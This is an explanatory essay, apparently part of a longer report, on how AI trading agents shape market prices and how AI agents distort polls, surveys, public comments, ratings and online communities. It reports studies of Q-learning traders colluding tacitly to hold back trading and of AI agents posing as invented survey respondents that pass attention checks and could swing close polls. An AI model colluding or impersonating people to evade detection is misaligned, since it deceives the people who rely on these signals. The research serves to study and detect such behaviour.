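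The main challenge comes from *Trading on Long-Term Information* (Garriott and Riordan, 2020), which studied 307 stocks on the Toronto Stock Exchange from 2005 to 2015, using records that identify the trader behind each order. The paper looked for informed investors, whose accounts had repeatedly built up large positions in the right direction before surprising earnings reports, and for "five-second traders", whose orders predicted the price change over the next five seconds.

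As trading sped up, the informed investors' profits around large earnings surprises grew almost linearly, to a total of 3 billion Canadian dollars by 2015. Those profits should have shrunk if fast traders were driving out research. The five-second traders made about 600 million dollars around small surprises until 2011, then began to lose money.

This is good evidence that some informed investors continued to do well, but weaker evidence that none gave up. To count as informed, an account had to be right many times over the 11 years. An investor who abandoned research in 2008 would have had fewer chances to qualify, so the method favours accounts that lasted. The profit figures also exclude research costs.

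Garriott and Riordan found no link between short-term trading and the jump ratio either, but they acknowledge that their version of the ratio may be a poor measure. It averaged about zero throughout, which would mean that almost none of the news arrived with the reports. Yet they estimate that about 80% of the price response to large surprises came in the week of the report and the week after. The US studies therefore still give reason to think that algorithmic trading discourages some research, though the size of the effect is uncertain and the data predate language-model agents.

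AI also makes research cheaper, which could more than make up for this. A program that reads 500 annual reports overnight might cut the analyst's bill from $100,000 to $1,000, and then even a small trading profit would cover it. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, model a market where information gets cheaper and find that traders spend more on gathering it than is good for the market as a whole, and trade too heavily on what they learn.

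### Faster prices with less research in them

Automation has a better record at getting existing information into prices. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) splits price changes into a lasting part and a temporary part. If a fund's large sale lowers a price by five cents and the price recovers afterwards, the fall was temporary. If the price stays down, traders have probably learned something. Overall, high-frequency traders bought and sold in the direction of the lasting changes and against the temporary ones, even on the most volatile days. They did this with orders that accepted a price already in the order book. The orders they left in the book for others to accept tended to lose out to better-informed traders.

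The data cover 26 high-frequency firms trading 120 US stocks on the NASDAQ exchange in 2008 and 2009. According to the 2013 version of the paper, these firms could predict price changes only over the next three or four seconds. Their trading followed public information, such as economic announcements, market-wide price movements, and an excess of buy or sell orders in the order book. Trading on this information doesn't require studying a company. The firms quickly passed on information that was already available, and slower traders lost money as a result.

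Prices can adjust faster while reflecting less research. Suppose a company's next report will justify a $10 rise in its share price. In a slow market, analysts discover $6 of this a month ahead, and their orders take a day to move the price. In a fast market, the orders take a second, but research pays less and analysts discover only $3. The fast market's price reflects what traders know sooner, but for most of the month it is $7 too low, compared with $4 in the slow market. Brogaard and colleagues measured how well prices keep up with new information from second to second, and Weller measured how much of a report's information they contain weeks before it comes out, so both findings can be right. Neither study shows what the same market would have been like without fast traders.

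People who do the research also try to keep their findings out of the price. Garriott and Riordan's informed investors spread their purchases over weeks and made most of them by posting a bid and waiting for someone to sell to them. They bought most when uninformed trading was heavy, which made their orders harder to notice. On average, the price fell slightly in the hours after they bought. The five-second traders didn't detect them, and sold to them before good news and bought from them before bad news.

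If the five-second traders had detected these purchases and copied them, the price would have risen sooner. Garriott and Riordan therefore suggest that more predatory trading might make prices more informative. Weller's concern is the opposite, but both views follow from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. Copying an analyst's trades gets her knowledge into the price but also weakens her incentive to acquire it.

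### Traders that learn from one another's prices

The programs in these studies mostly followed rules that people had written. Some newer ones use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that are rewarded. If several such programs trade in one market, each learns from prices that the others' experiments helped set.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) simulated such a market. In every round, an asset gets a new value, which the AI traders know. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price. The AI traders use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running score for each action in each situation and usually picks the one with the highest score. They can't communicate, and they remember only the previous round's value and price.

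The AI traders learned to trade less on what they knew than competing traders would. This kept the price from moving against them and earned them more than competing would have. It also meant that the price reflected less of their knowledge. Liquidity fell, and prices were further from the asset's value.

The traders learned to hold back in one of two ways, depending on the market. If there was little random trading and prices were not already efficient, they learned to punish traders who didn't hold back. An unusually large order moved the price noticeably, and the other traders responded by trading aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits, including the offender's. This collusion was stronger with fewer traders. It also limits how informative prices can get. The traders have to infer one another's orders from the price, so a more informative price makes collusion easier, and the collusion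 then makes the price less informative.

In other markets, the traders held back because of a mistake in how they learned. Suppose a bold order earns $6 on average and a cautious one earns $5, but random trading raises or lowers the result of each bold order by $10. An agent whose first bold order earns $16 places more of them and eventually learns that the average is $6. An agent whose first bold order loses $4 gives bold orders a low score and may never place another. About half the agents end up too cautious, and nothing they observe later corrects them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it works only if all the traders use similarly naive algorithms. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, so it doesn't estimate how common collusion is in real markets.

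In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used more capable agents, whose neural networks could choose any split between a share and cash. They simulated ten US stocks, including IBM and Coca-Cola, and based other investors' demand on institutions' actual holdings from 1982 to 2021. Each simulation had one, two or five AI traders, whose combined wealth was 1%, 5% or 10% of the company's market value. The agents couldn't base their decisions on past trades, which ruled out collusion. For comparison, the researchers calculated what fully rational traders who knew exactly how the market worked would have done.

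The gap was widest with five traders and the most wealth. The first row below is worked out from the study's average percentage changes, so its figures are approximate:

| | No extra traders | Five AI traders | Five rational traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of price variation that public information could predict | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Share of a temporary price fall that the traders prevented | 0% | −0.5% | 15% |
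| Traders' average return per period | – | −1.8% | 1.2% |

The AI traders made prices more efficient, because public information left less to predict. But they achieved only about two-thirds of the improvement that rational traders would have. They didn't help at all when a temporary increase in the supply of shares lowered the price. Rational traders would have bought, expecting the price to recover. The AI traders had learned that a low price usually means weak demand, and they couldn't tell the two causes apart.

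The trouble arose partly because the agents learned together. During training, each agent places random orders to see what happens, and these orders move the prices that the other agents are learning from. Gufler and colleagues trained one agent alongside four rational traders and another alongside four agents that were still experimenting, then had both trade against the same AI opponents. The agent trained with rational traders earned 2.8% more per period. When the agents trained with one other trader instead of four, the difference was 0.2% to 0.3%.

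A finer comparison suggests that experimenting is a smaller problem than the 2.8% implies. The five AI traders' returns were 3.0 percentage points below those of rational traders. Experimenting by the other agents accounted for 1.0 point, and the difficulty of learning a good strategy, even against opponents that had stopped experimenting, accounted for another 2.9. The AI opponents left more profit unclaimed than rational ones would have, which narrowed the gap by 0.9 points. Real trading firms train largely on past data instead of placing random orders with real money, so the simulation may overstate the damage. But when a firm retrains its program and puts it back into the market, it also changes the prices its competitors learn from.

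Learning programs may even drift toward prices that are persistently too high. Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, prove this for a model with two agents. One represents all the market makers and decides how far each trade moves the price, and the other represents everyone who trades with them. Both own some of the asset and value it at the current price. An agent's expected gain in a round is

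κ × price × the amount it owns,

where κ is the average percentage by which trading moves the price. Since both agents own some of the asset, both gain on paper when κ is positive. Foscari and colleagues show that agents that repeatedly adjust their strategies toward higher gains will, in a finite time, reach a combination that keeps pushing the price up.

For example, suppose buying and selling are equally likely, and a purchase raises the price by 2% while a sale lowers it by 1%. Relative to the fundamental value, which here is the price that outside events alone would have produced, the logarithm of the price then grows on average by

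½ ln(1.02) + ½ ln(0.99) ≈ 0.0049

per round. At that rate, the price reaches twice the fundamental value in about 142 rounds.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. No one can bet against the asset, and no one trades on its fundamental value, so nothing pulls the price back down. The total cash in the model is also fixed, so the two agents can't both turn their paper gains into money. Prices would be harder to inflate in a real market with informed sellers.

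None of these three papers used language models. The best evidence on whether language models collude in the same way is a 2025 experiment by Anand and colleagues, cited in Brunnermeier's *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026). Q-learning traders coordinated more than language models did, and the language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Collusion among Q-learning traders therefore doesn't show that language-model traders will collude. So far, shared errors are a better-documented threat to prices from language models than collusion is.

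### Working back from a price to what traders know

Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, presented that paper in August 2026 at Jackson Hole, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium. His main concern is that prices could contain information that people can't extract. To learn something from a price, people have to know roughly how traders turn information into orders, so that they can work back from the price to the information. They can't do this if AI agents trade on reasoning that nobody can follow.

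Suppose a share falls by $2 on a day without public news. If informed traders usually move a price by half of the gap between it and what they think the share is worth, they probably think it is worth $4 less than it was trading for before the fall. But if the traders use programs and nobody knows how those programs respond, the fraction could be anything from 0.1 to 2, and the traders could think the share is worth anywhere from $1 to $20 less. The price moved because of what somebody knows, but an outsider learns little more than the direction. If many different programs are reacting to one another, even the direction might be misleading.

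Brunnermeier compares this to a move in the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The experts could see the move but misread it because they didn't understand its purpose. They worked it out later, which suggests that some market behaviour that looks unreadable at first may become readable with study.

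He expects several consequences if it doesn't:

- Human traders who can't explain a price move will hesitate to trade against it, so there will be fewer buyers in a sudden fall.
- Less sophisticated investors may leave the market because they can't learn from prices what better-informed traders know.
- Central banks, which use market prices to gauge what investors expect, will learn less from them. Those prices already reflect investors' guesses about the central bank, and it can't subtract its own influence without understanding how investors make those guesses.

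Brunnermeier explicitly presents this as an adverse scenario, and he thinks the benefits of AI for finance will probably outweigh the risks. He calls his policy suggestions speculative. A later section covers his views on trading halts, off switches and separate venues. The paper contains no measurements of how readable prices are now or whether AI has changed this.

Prices were never easy to read, either. The informed investors Garriott and Riordan studied hid their trading well enough that neither fast traders nor the researchers' measures of price impact could detect it. People also learn from many things they can't explain, as long as those things behave consistently. Brunnermeier himself gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for seven decades before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, an investor who knows nothing about the programs that caused a price fall could check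 whether past falls of this kind came before bad earnings.

He answers that aspirin works the same way whether or not people study it, whereas AI traders adapt. A pattern that held last year may disappear after the next retraining, or because other programs have begun to exploit it. The disagreement is therefore about how stable the link is between prices and later events, which researchers can measure. For example, they can calculate Weller's jump ratio without knowing how traders think, so they could use it to compare shares that AI agents trade heavily with shares that they don't.

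Many people can respond to a price without working out why it changed. A baker who sees that flour has become expensive uses less of it, whether the cause was a drought or a new tax, and this works as long as the price is roughly right. Unreadable prices are a bigger problem for people who need to know why a price moved, such as a central banker deciding whether to change interest rates or an investor deciding whether a crash is a mistake.

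### Whether agents can discover anything

*When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* (Mises Wire, April 2026) raises a more radical objection, that prices set by agents contain no discoveries. It bases this on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that prices let them use it without anyone having to know it all. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and people may discover it only when they have to choose. A shopper who pays $12 instead of walking to a cheaper shop may not have known beforehand how much avoiding the walk was worth to her.

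According to the article, two AI agents can't make this kind of discovery. The buyer's agent has a budget and a list of requirements, and the seller's agent has a minimum profit. The price they agree on was already implicit in those instructions. By the article's account, a market of agents is therefore closer to central planning than to a real market.

The comparison with central planning is weak because agents that spend their owners' money still compete for scarce goods. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) gives the usual reason an AI planner would fail, which is that prices don't exist until people compete for such goods, so a computer can't simply collect them. The budgets and preferences also still belong to people, since agents act on behalf of human principals (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025).

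People's instructions to their agents can also together determine a price that nobody knows. Suppose five people each send an agent to buy the same model of kettle. The most they would pay is $60, $55, $45, $35 and $25. Five sellers' agents each have one kettle to sell, and the least they would accept is $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60. Three kettles are sold, at a single price between $40 and $45. None of the ten people could have worked this out, because each knew only one of the ten numbers.

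Now suppose the person who would have paid $55 hears that the kettle leaks and lowers her limit to $30. Only two kettles sell, at a price between $35 and $40. Programs place every order in both cases, but what she heard still lowers the price by about $5. Anyone following the price would learn that demand had weakened, but not that the kettle leaks.

The objection is stronger for things people haven't told their agents. The woman can lower her limit only if she learns about the leak and remembers to update her instructions. If she were in the shop, she might notice a loose lid and put the kettle back. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog that also takes a Hayekian view, predicts that the main difficulty in such markets will be learning and expressing what people want, because carrying out the trades will be easy. Agents could help people do this, for example by asking them to choose among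 a few options. A later version of Shahidi and colleagues' *The Coasean Singularity* says that agents make it easier to find out what people prefer, but warns that they could also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare.

Fixed instructions are also easy to exploit. Mises Wire points out that if a company's purchasing agent ranks suppliers by a score, suppliers can work on the score instead of the product, and an agent may be slower than a person to notice. The article's example is online advertising, where it estimates that 20% to 30% of spending is lost to fraud, much of it on clicks by bots. Automated buyers can do badly when they pay for something that is easy to fake. But by the same estimate, most of the money doesn't go to fraud, so the example doesn't show that advertising prices contain no information.

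How agents fill the gaps in their instructions may matter most. *An Economy of AI Agents* explains that prices can still reflect what people want, despite agents' mistakes, if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents are built on the same model, their mistakes may not be independent or average out to zero. Suppose the five kettle buyers don't give a limit, and their agents all assume that $50 is reasonable. With the same five sellers, the price is then exactly $50, whatever the buyers would have been willing to pay.

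## Reading public opinion when AI agents also speak

If five agents all assume that $50 is a reasonable price for a kettle, buyers who overpay lose money and have a reason to change their agents' instructions. Owners have no such reason when the same agents all give the kettle four stars, because they lose nothing from the rating even if the kettle leaks.

Polls, ratings and trending lists, like markets, turn many small acts into a public number that other people react to. But in a market, traders lose money when they are wrong, a later event shows how accurate the prices were, and the exchange records who traded. Most ways of reading opinion lack at least one of these features, and many lack all three.

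| Public number | Does a wrong input cost whoever made it? | What eventually tests the number? | Who can trace the inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | Yes | Company earnings | Exchange and regulators |
| Prediction-market price | Yes | The event itself | Exchange |
| Poll before an election | No | The election | Survey firm, in part |
| Poll on a policy | No | Usually nothing | Survey firm, in part |
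| Product rating | Rarely | Buyers' experience | Platform, in part |
| Count of public comments | No | Usually nothing | Often nobody |

Errors in opinion systems may therefore last longer than errors in markets. A town council that misreads what residents think about moving a bus stop may never find out. But opinion has no equivalent of forced selling. The quant funds of August 2007 had to cut their positions within days because they were losing borrowed money, while nobody is forced to give up an unpopular view. This makes a sudden crash in opinion less likely than a slow drift that nobody corrects. This is an inference from how the two systems work, since researchers have not compared how long errors last in each.

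### Prediction markets

Prediction markets fall between the two. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. A contract may be about an election, as a poll may be, but traders who are wrong lose money, and the contract has an end date. The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency. Their combined trading doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sports (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*).

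Polymarket's trades are public, but the identities of its account owners are not. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the data firm Bitquery, covers 1.65 billion trades from September 2025 to August 2026. Bitquery counted an account as machine-run if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. The 0.5% of accounts that met this test accounted for 63% of the trades and 28% of the money traded.

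In August 2026, these accounts did 30.8% of trading by value, and 48.6% of the value traded had one of them on at least one side, so about 13% had one on both sides (2 × 30.8 − 48.6). The other 87% involved a person, or a program too slow to meet the test. Machine-run accounts did 55% of the trading in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, but only 16% when settlement was more than a week away. An election market is therefore probably much less automated for most of its life than trading overall.

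These programs seem to compete mainly on price and speed. Silverman, Popper and Patino used a broader definition of a bot in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* and found that such accounts made $131 million from the start of 2025, while everyone else lost the same amount. Joshua Della Vedova, the finance professor who devised the definition, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots did but bought later and at worse prices. This is weaker evidence of good human judgement than it seems, because someone who always pays 97 cents for contracts with a 95% chance of paying out is nearly always right and still loses money. In Bitquery's figures for short-lived markets in August 2026, however, machines lost slightly even before fees.

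*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI traders can combine information that is split among them. Three agents received private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question, then traded a contract on the answer. In the two easiest versions, the typical market priced the right answer at almost $1. In a harder version the price was 73 cents, and in the hardest it was 50 cents, no better than a coin toss. The hardest version requires each trader to reason about what the other traders think the others know, which people also find difficult. Newer models did better on the other three versions, but on the hardest they mostly replaced confident wrong answers with prices near 50 cents.

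This is evidence against the Mises Wire claim that a market of agents can't discover anything. None of the three agents knew the answer, and in the easier versions the price revealed it. But the clues came from outside, and letting the agents post messages to one another didn't make the prices more accurate.

Prediction markets have a mixed record on real elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) used trading data that Kalshi supplied for the month before the 2024 US election. It compared forecasts by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On the national race, Kalshi and three other sources of betting odds scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three poll-based models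 scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

That gap is less decisive than it looks because there was only one national result. A forecaster who gave Donald Trump a 58% chance every day would have scored 0.176, so the gap reflects about eight percentage points of confidence in a single event. Kalshi also did better in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all of them, so these results add less evidence than seven unrelated races would. In 24 House districts where few people traded, the market did worse than the model it was compared with.

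The paper is more informative about how prices form. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, which suggests that many were backing the candidate they liked. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their bets were unrelated to the politics of their home areas. A market can therefore be accurate with unrepresentative traders, as long as those who move the price are trying to be right. Pollsters have to account for who answers, because they estimate a population's views from a sample.

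The big exchanges did less well in other comparisons. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study of more than 2,500 markets from 2024, in which Kalshi beat chance in 78% of cases and Polymarket in 67%. PredictIt, a much smaller exchange with a low limit on bets, did best. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that prediction markets were no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the 2026 midterm campaign. They did better close to election day, when the polls were out of date.

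Having money at stake doesn't make traders correct errors quickly, either. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made random trades that shifted the price in 817 markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probability estimates were harder to shift. For elections, that outside source usually depends on polls, so corrupted polls could weaken the markets too.

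Even an accurate prediction-market price measures how likely an event is, not whether people want it. A contract on whether the council will move the bus stop could trade at 90 cents while most residents oppose the move, so the council still has to ask residents what they think.

### Online surveys

Many researchers measure public opinion through online panels, where people sign up to answer questionnaires for a small fee each. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers these surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading.

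Westwood then calculated how few false answers would have changed the results of seven close national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false answers for the trailing candidate would have changed who was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

Suppose 1,600 people answer a poll, with 784 (49%) for one candidate and 768 (48%) for the other. The lead is 16 people, so 17 false answers for the trailing candidate would reverse it. Averaging many polls only partly protects against this. In a simulation of ten polls of 1,500 people each, adding fewer than 30 false answers to each of five polls made a narrow lead look like a tie.

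Those agents had instructions to favour one side. Most people who send an agent to a survey presumably just want the fee, and their agents distort the results less per answer. With no partisan instruction, Westwood's agent chose the Democrat for president in 2028 in 56.3% of runs and the Republican in 38.3%. If real voters were tied at 48% each and 160 of a poll's 1,600 respondents were agents like this, the poll would show the Democrat ahead by 1.8 points. About 30 agents with partisan instructions could produce the same lead.

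A bigger sample wouldn't remove the false lead. With 16,000 respondents and the same proportion of agents, the margin of error on each candidate's share would shrink from about 2.5 points to 0.8, but the lead would still be 1.8 points.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) examines how many agents are actually answering surveys. Its survey, which included tests to detect agents, was given to 211 people in person, several AI agents, and between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms. The in-person group showed how often the tests wrongly flag people as agents.

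| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five best tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), via CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, about 4% of Prolific's respondents and about 40% of MTurk's were agents. The failure rate on Prolific was not clearly different from that of the people tested in person. People may also fail more often when unsupervised, for instance by pasting in an answer they looked up, so even the corrected figures could be too high. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

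The flagged answers changed at least one result. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. Without the flagged answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average. But this question was unusually likely to show such a shift, and the shift doesn't prove that agents gave the flagged answers, because people who had used AI to help them answer would tend to approve of it too.

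In another study, researchers using a detection tool from Prolific, which funded the work, flagged far fewer responses, under 1% of about 4,800 from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The flagged answers were worse than those chatbots gave in the researchers' tests, so the lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks most came from old-fashioned scripts. The study recruited people with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the gap between its 16% for MTurk and the 41% that Zhang and colleagues found.

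Westwood objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, made a similar complaint about Westwood's unpublished code. Gordon is a co-author of the reply, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. Their main argument is that passing one survey's checks is much easier than lasting in a managed panel, which tracks each member's identity, devices and answers over time. Westwood's experiments didn't test that, and the paper reporting them acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts on the panel and that the pollster would have to select those accounts.

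Much of the bad data in online surveys may come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in filling out surveys for money, in which apparent bots turned out to be people with little English. Other respondents use a chatbot to write part of their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. When a chatbot writes part of an answer, the text may reflect the chatbot's view of the subject rather than the respondent's.

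Surveys that anyone can answer through an open link, without a recruited panel, are the most exposed to AI-generated responses. In September 2025, podiatry researchers in Australia put one online and expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in three weeks, and then the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* says the team suspected AI had generated most of them. The sudden increase made the problem obvious, but if only 30 false responses had arrived, the team might not have noticed, even though almost half of the sample would have been false.

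Low survey payments have given panels some protection from AI agents. Zhang and colleagues commissioned one agent from a designer who knew all their tests. The tests it faced never caught it, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured, because the cost of running agents has fallen so fast. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that freely available agents, which cost only electricity once the hardware is in place, completed a survey about as well as commercial ones. Each of the nine agents they tested failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all.

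The cost argument also applies only to people who answer surveys for the fee. At $6.23 each, the 97 false answers in Westwood's worst case would cost about $600, which is little to someone trying to influence an election campaign. The main obstacle for that person is getting the accounts into the sample.

Agents are hardest to detect when they imitate whole people. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for spotting machine-written text easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents with detailed personas. Combining clues from a respondent's behaviour across the survey helped considerably. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest also looking at the whole sample, because answers from near-identical agents vary less than people's do. If a survey's answers grow more alike from year to year,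 more of them may be coming from agents, even if each answer looks normal.

Surveys that choose their respondents are much safer. If a research institute draws addresses at random and sends interviewers to them, an agent can't volunteer, and *Public opinion trends in American society* describes fake respondents as virtually nonexistent in face-to-face interviews. Such surveys are slow and expensive, which is why so many researchers use panels. (A later section covers ways to verify that panel members are people.)

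### Public consultations

Governments also invite comments on proposed rules, usually from anyone who wants to write. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that generated about 8.5 million of the fake comments, which supported repeal and often used real people's names without permission. A 19-year-old student submitted another 7.7 million opposing repeal, under invented names.

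None of this required a language model. The data scientist Jeff Kao later recovered part of the human signal by grouping comments with near-identical wording and setting them aside. He estimated that more than 99% of the roughly 800,000 remaining comments favoured keeping net neutrality. Their writers weren't a representative sample of Americans, since people who write their own comments tend to care a great deal about the issue. The filter worked because producing millions of comments still meant reusing sentences.

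Language models remove that giveaway. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all comments submitted. Weiss then told the government, which removed his comments. When Weiss asked people to tell the generated comments from genuine ones, they did no better than guessing.

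A newer case shows that it can be hard to tell whether a campaign has organised real people or invented them. In 2025, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to phase out gas heaters, and its board rejected the rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the comments had come through CiviClick, a campaign platform that uses AI. When agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written. The sample was too small to estimate how many of the comments were false, and the board may have had other reasons for its decision.

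The harm from a flood of comments depends on how officials use them. US agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, so a thousand rewordings of one argument shouldn't add to its weight. But officials may take the volume as a sign of public anger. The flood can also make them miss the one letter from a heating engineer who has spotted a mistake in the draft.

### Likes, reviews and trending lists

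A like takes even less effort than a comment, and platforms automatically use likes to rank content. False likes can therefore bring content to more real people, who then add signals of their own. In a 2013 experiment on a news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments a single false upvote as soon as they appeared, and those comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average. When comments received a false downvote instead, readers corrected it.

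Estimates of the automated share, like those for web traffic, depend on what researchers count. Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. For trending lists, the relevant measure is the share of places that fake activity wins, which can be far higher. Elmas and colleagues (2021), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, found that coordinated posts that accounts quickly deleted created at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten worldwide trends during the periods they studied. Tripadvisor classed about 8% of the reviews it received in 2024 as fake, though people wrote many of those.

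Paying to take part helps only if faking activity also costs money. Polymarket charged no transaction fees for a long time, so traders could cheaply buy and sell between their own accounts to make a market look busy. Columbia University researchers estimated that such trades made up 17% of activity in its election markets and 45% in its sports markets (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who used trading volume to measure public interest in a candidate would have been partly measuring these trades.

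In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of large groups of AI personas that coordinate with one another and are harder to spot because they pass for ordinary users. The Max Planck Society's summary, *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, names "synthetic consensus" as the main danger. People who believe that almost everyone around them holds a view may adopt it or stop arguing against it. Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the paper, also worked on the naming-game experiments, in which a small committed minority could sometimes win over a whole population. A swarm could act as that minority. In the kettle example, its personas would look like additional owners and add to the shared bias.

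The article is a policy warning and doesn't measure how much influence such swarms have had. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because false material was already plentiful and few people went looking for it. A study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign by Eady and colleagues (2023) supports their view. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and the researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

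Those results deserve weight, but they concern crude accounts that mostly reached people who already agreed with them, so they are weaker evidence about personas that spend months as members of a local gardening forum. They also concern only persuasion, and a swarm that persuades nobody can still mislead a politician who reads the forum to find out what gardeners think.

### When people stop contributing

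Human signals can also disappear because people stop sending them. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak and about 4,000 in December 2025. Programmers can now ask a chatbot the same questions and get answers in seconds.

AI is only one explanation for the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. The number of questions was falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many common questions already had answers on the site, and newcomers had long complained about strict moderators. To separate these causes, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions were less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites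 within six months. This is good evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the early decline, but it doesn't show how much of the later collapse was due to AI. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no similar drop in programming communities on Reddit, possibly because people go there for company as well as answers.

A question to a chatbot is still a human signal. It shows, for example, that a software update has broken something. But it now goes into one company's private logs, where other programmers can't see it, and nobody posts the fix that worked.

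Wikipedia has had a milder decline in readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It attributed the drop to AI answers in search engines and young people's preference for social video. It found the decline only after improving its bot filters, which showed that an apparent surge in readers that spring had largely been bots. Part of any such trend may therefore reflect how well a site can tell bots from people. Having fewer readers doesn't immediately mean fewer facts on the site, since most readers never edit, but the foundation worries that it could mean fewer editors in later years, because volunteers start out as readers.

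Language models learn from what people publish, and a growing share of new text comes from the models themselves. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output get worse, losing rare cases first, and called this model collapse. How much worse they get depends largely on whether the original data are kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation learns from data that include the previous generation's output. If the new data *replace* the old, the error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first. If the new data are *added* to the old, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times as large, which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, replacing the data makes the error ten times as large, while adding to them makes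 it at most about 1.55 times as large, even though human data are by then only a tenth of the total. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern. The human data keep their influence because every generation trains on them. But old data don't cover new events, so a model trained on every past kettle review still wouldn't know about this year's faulty batch.

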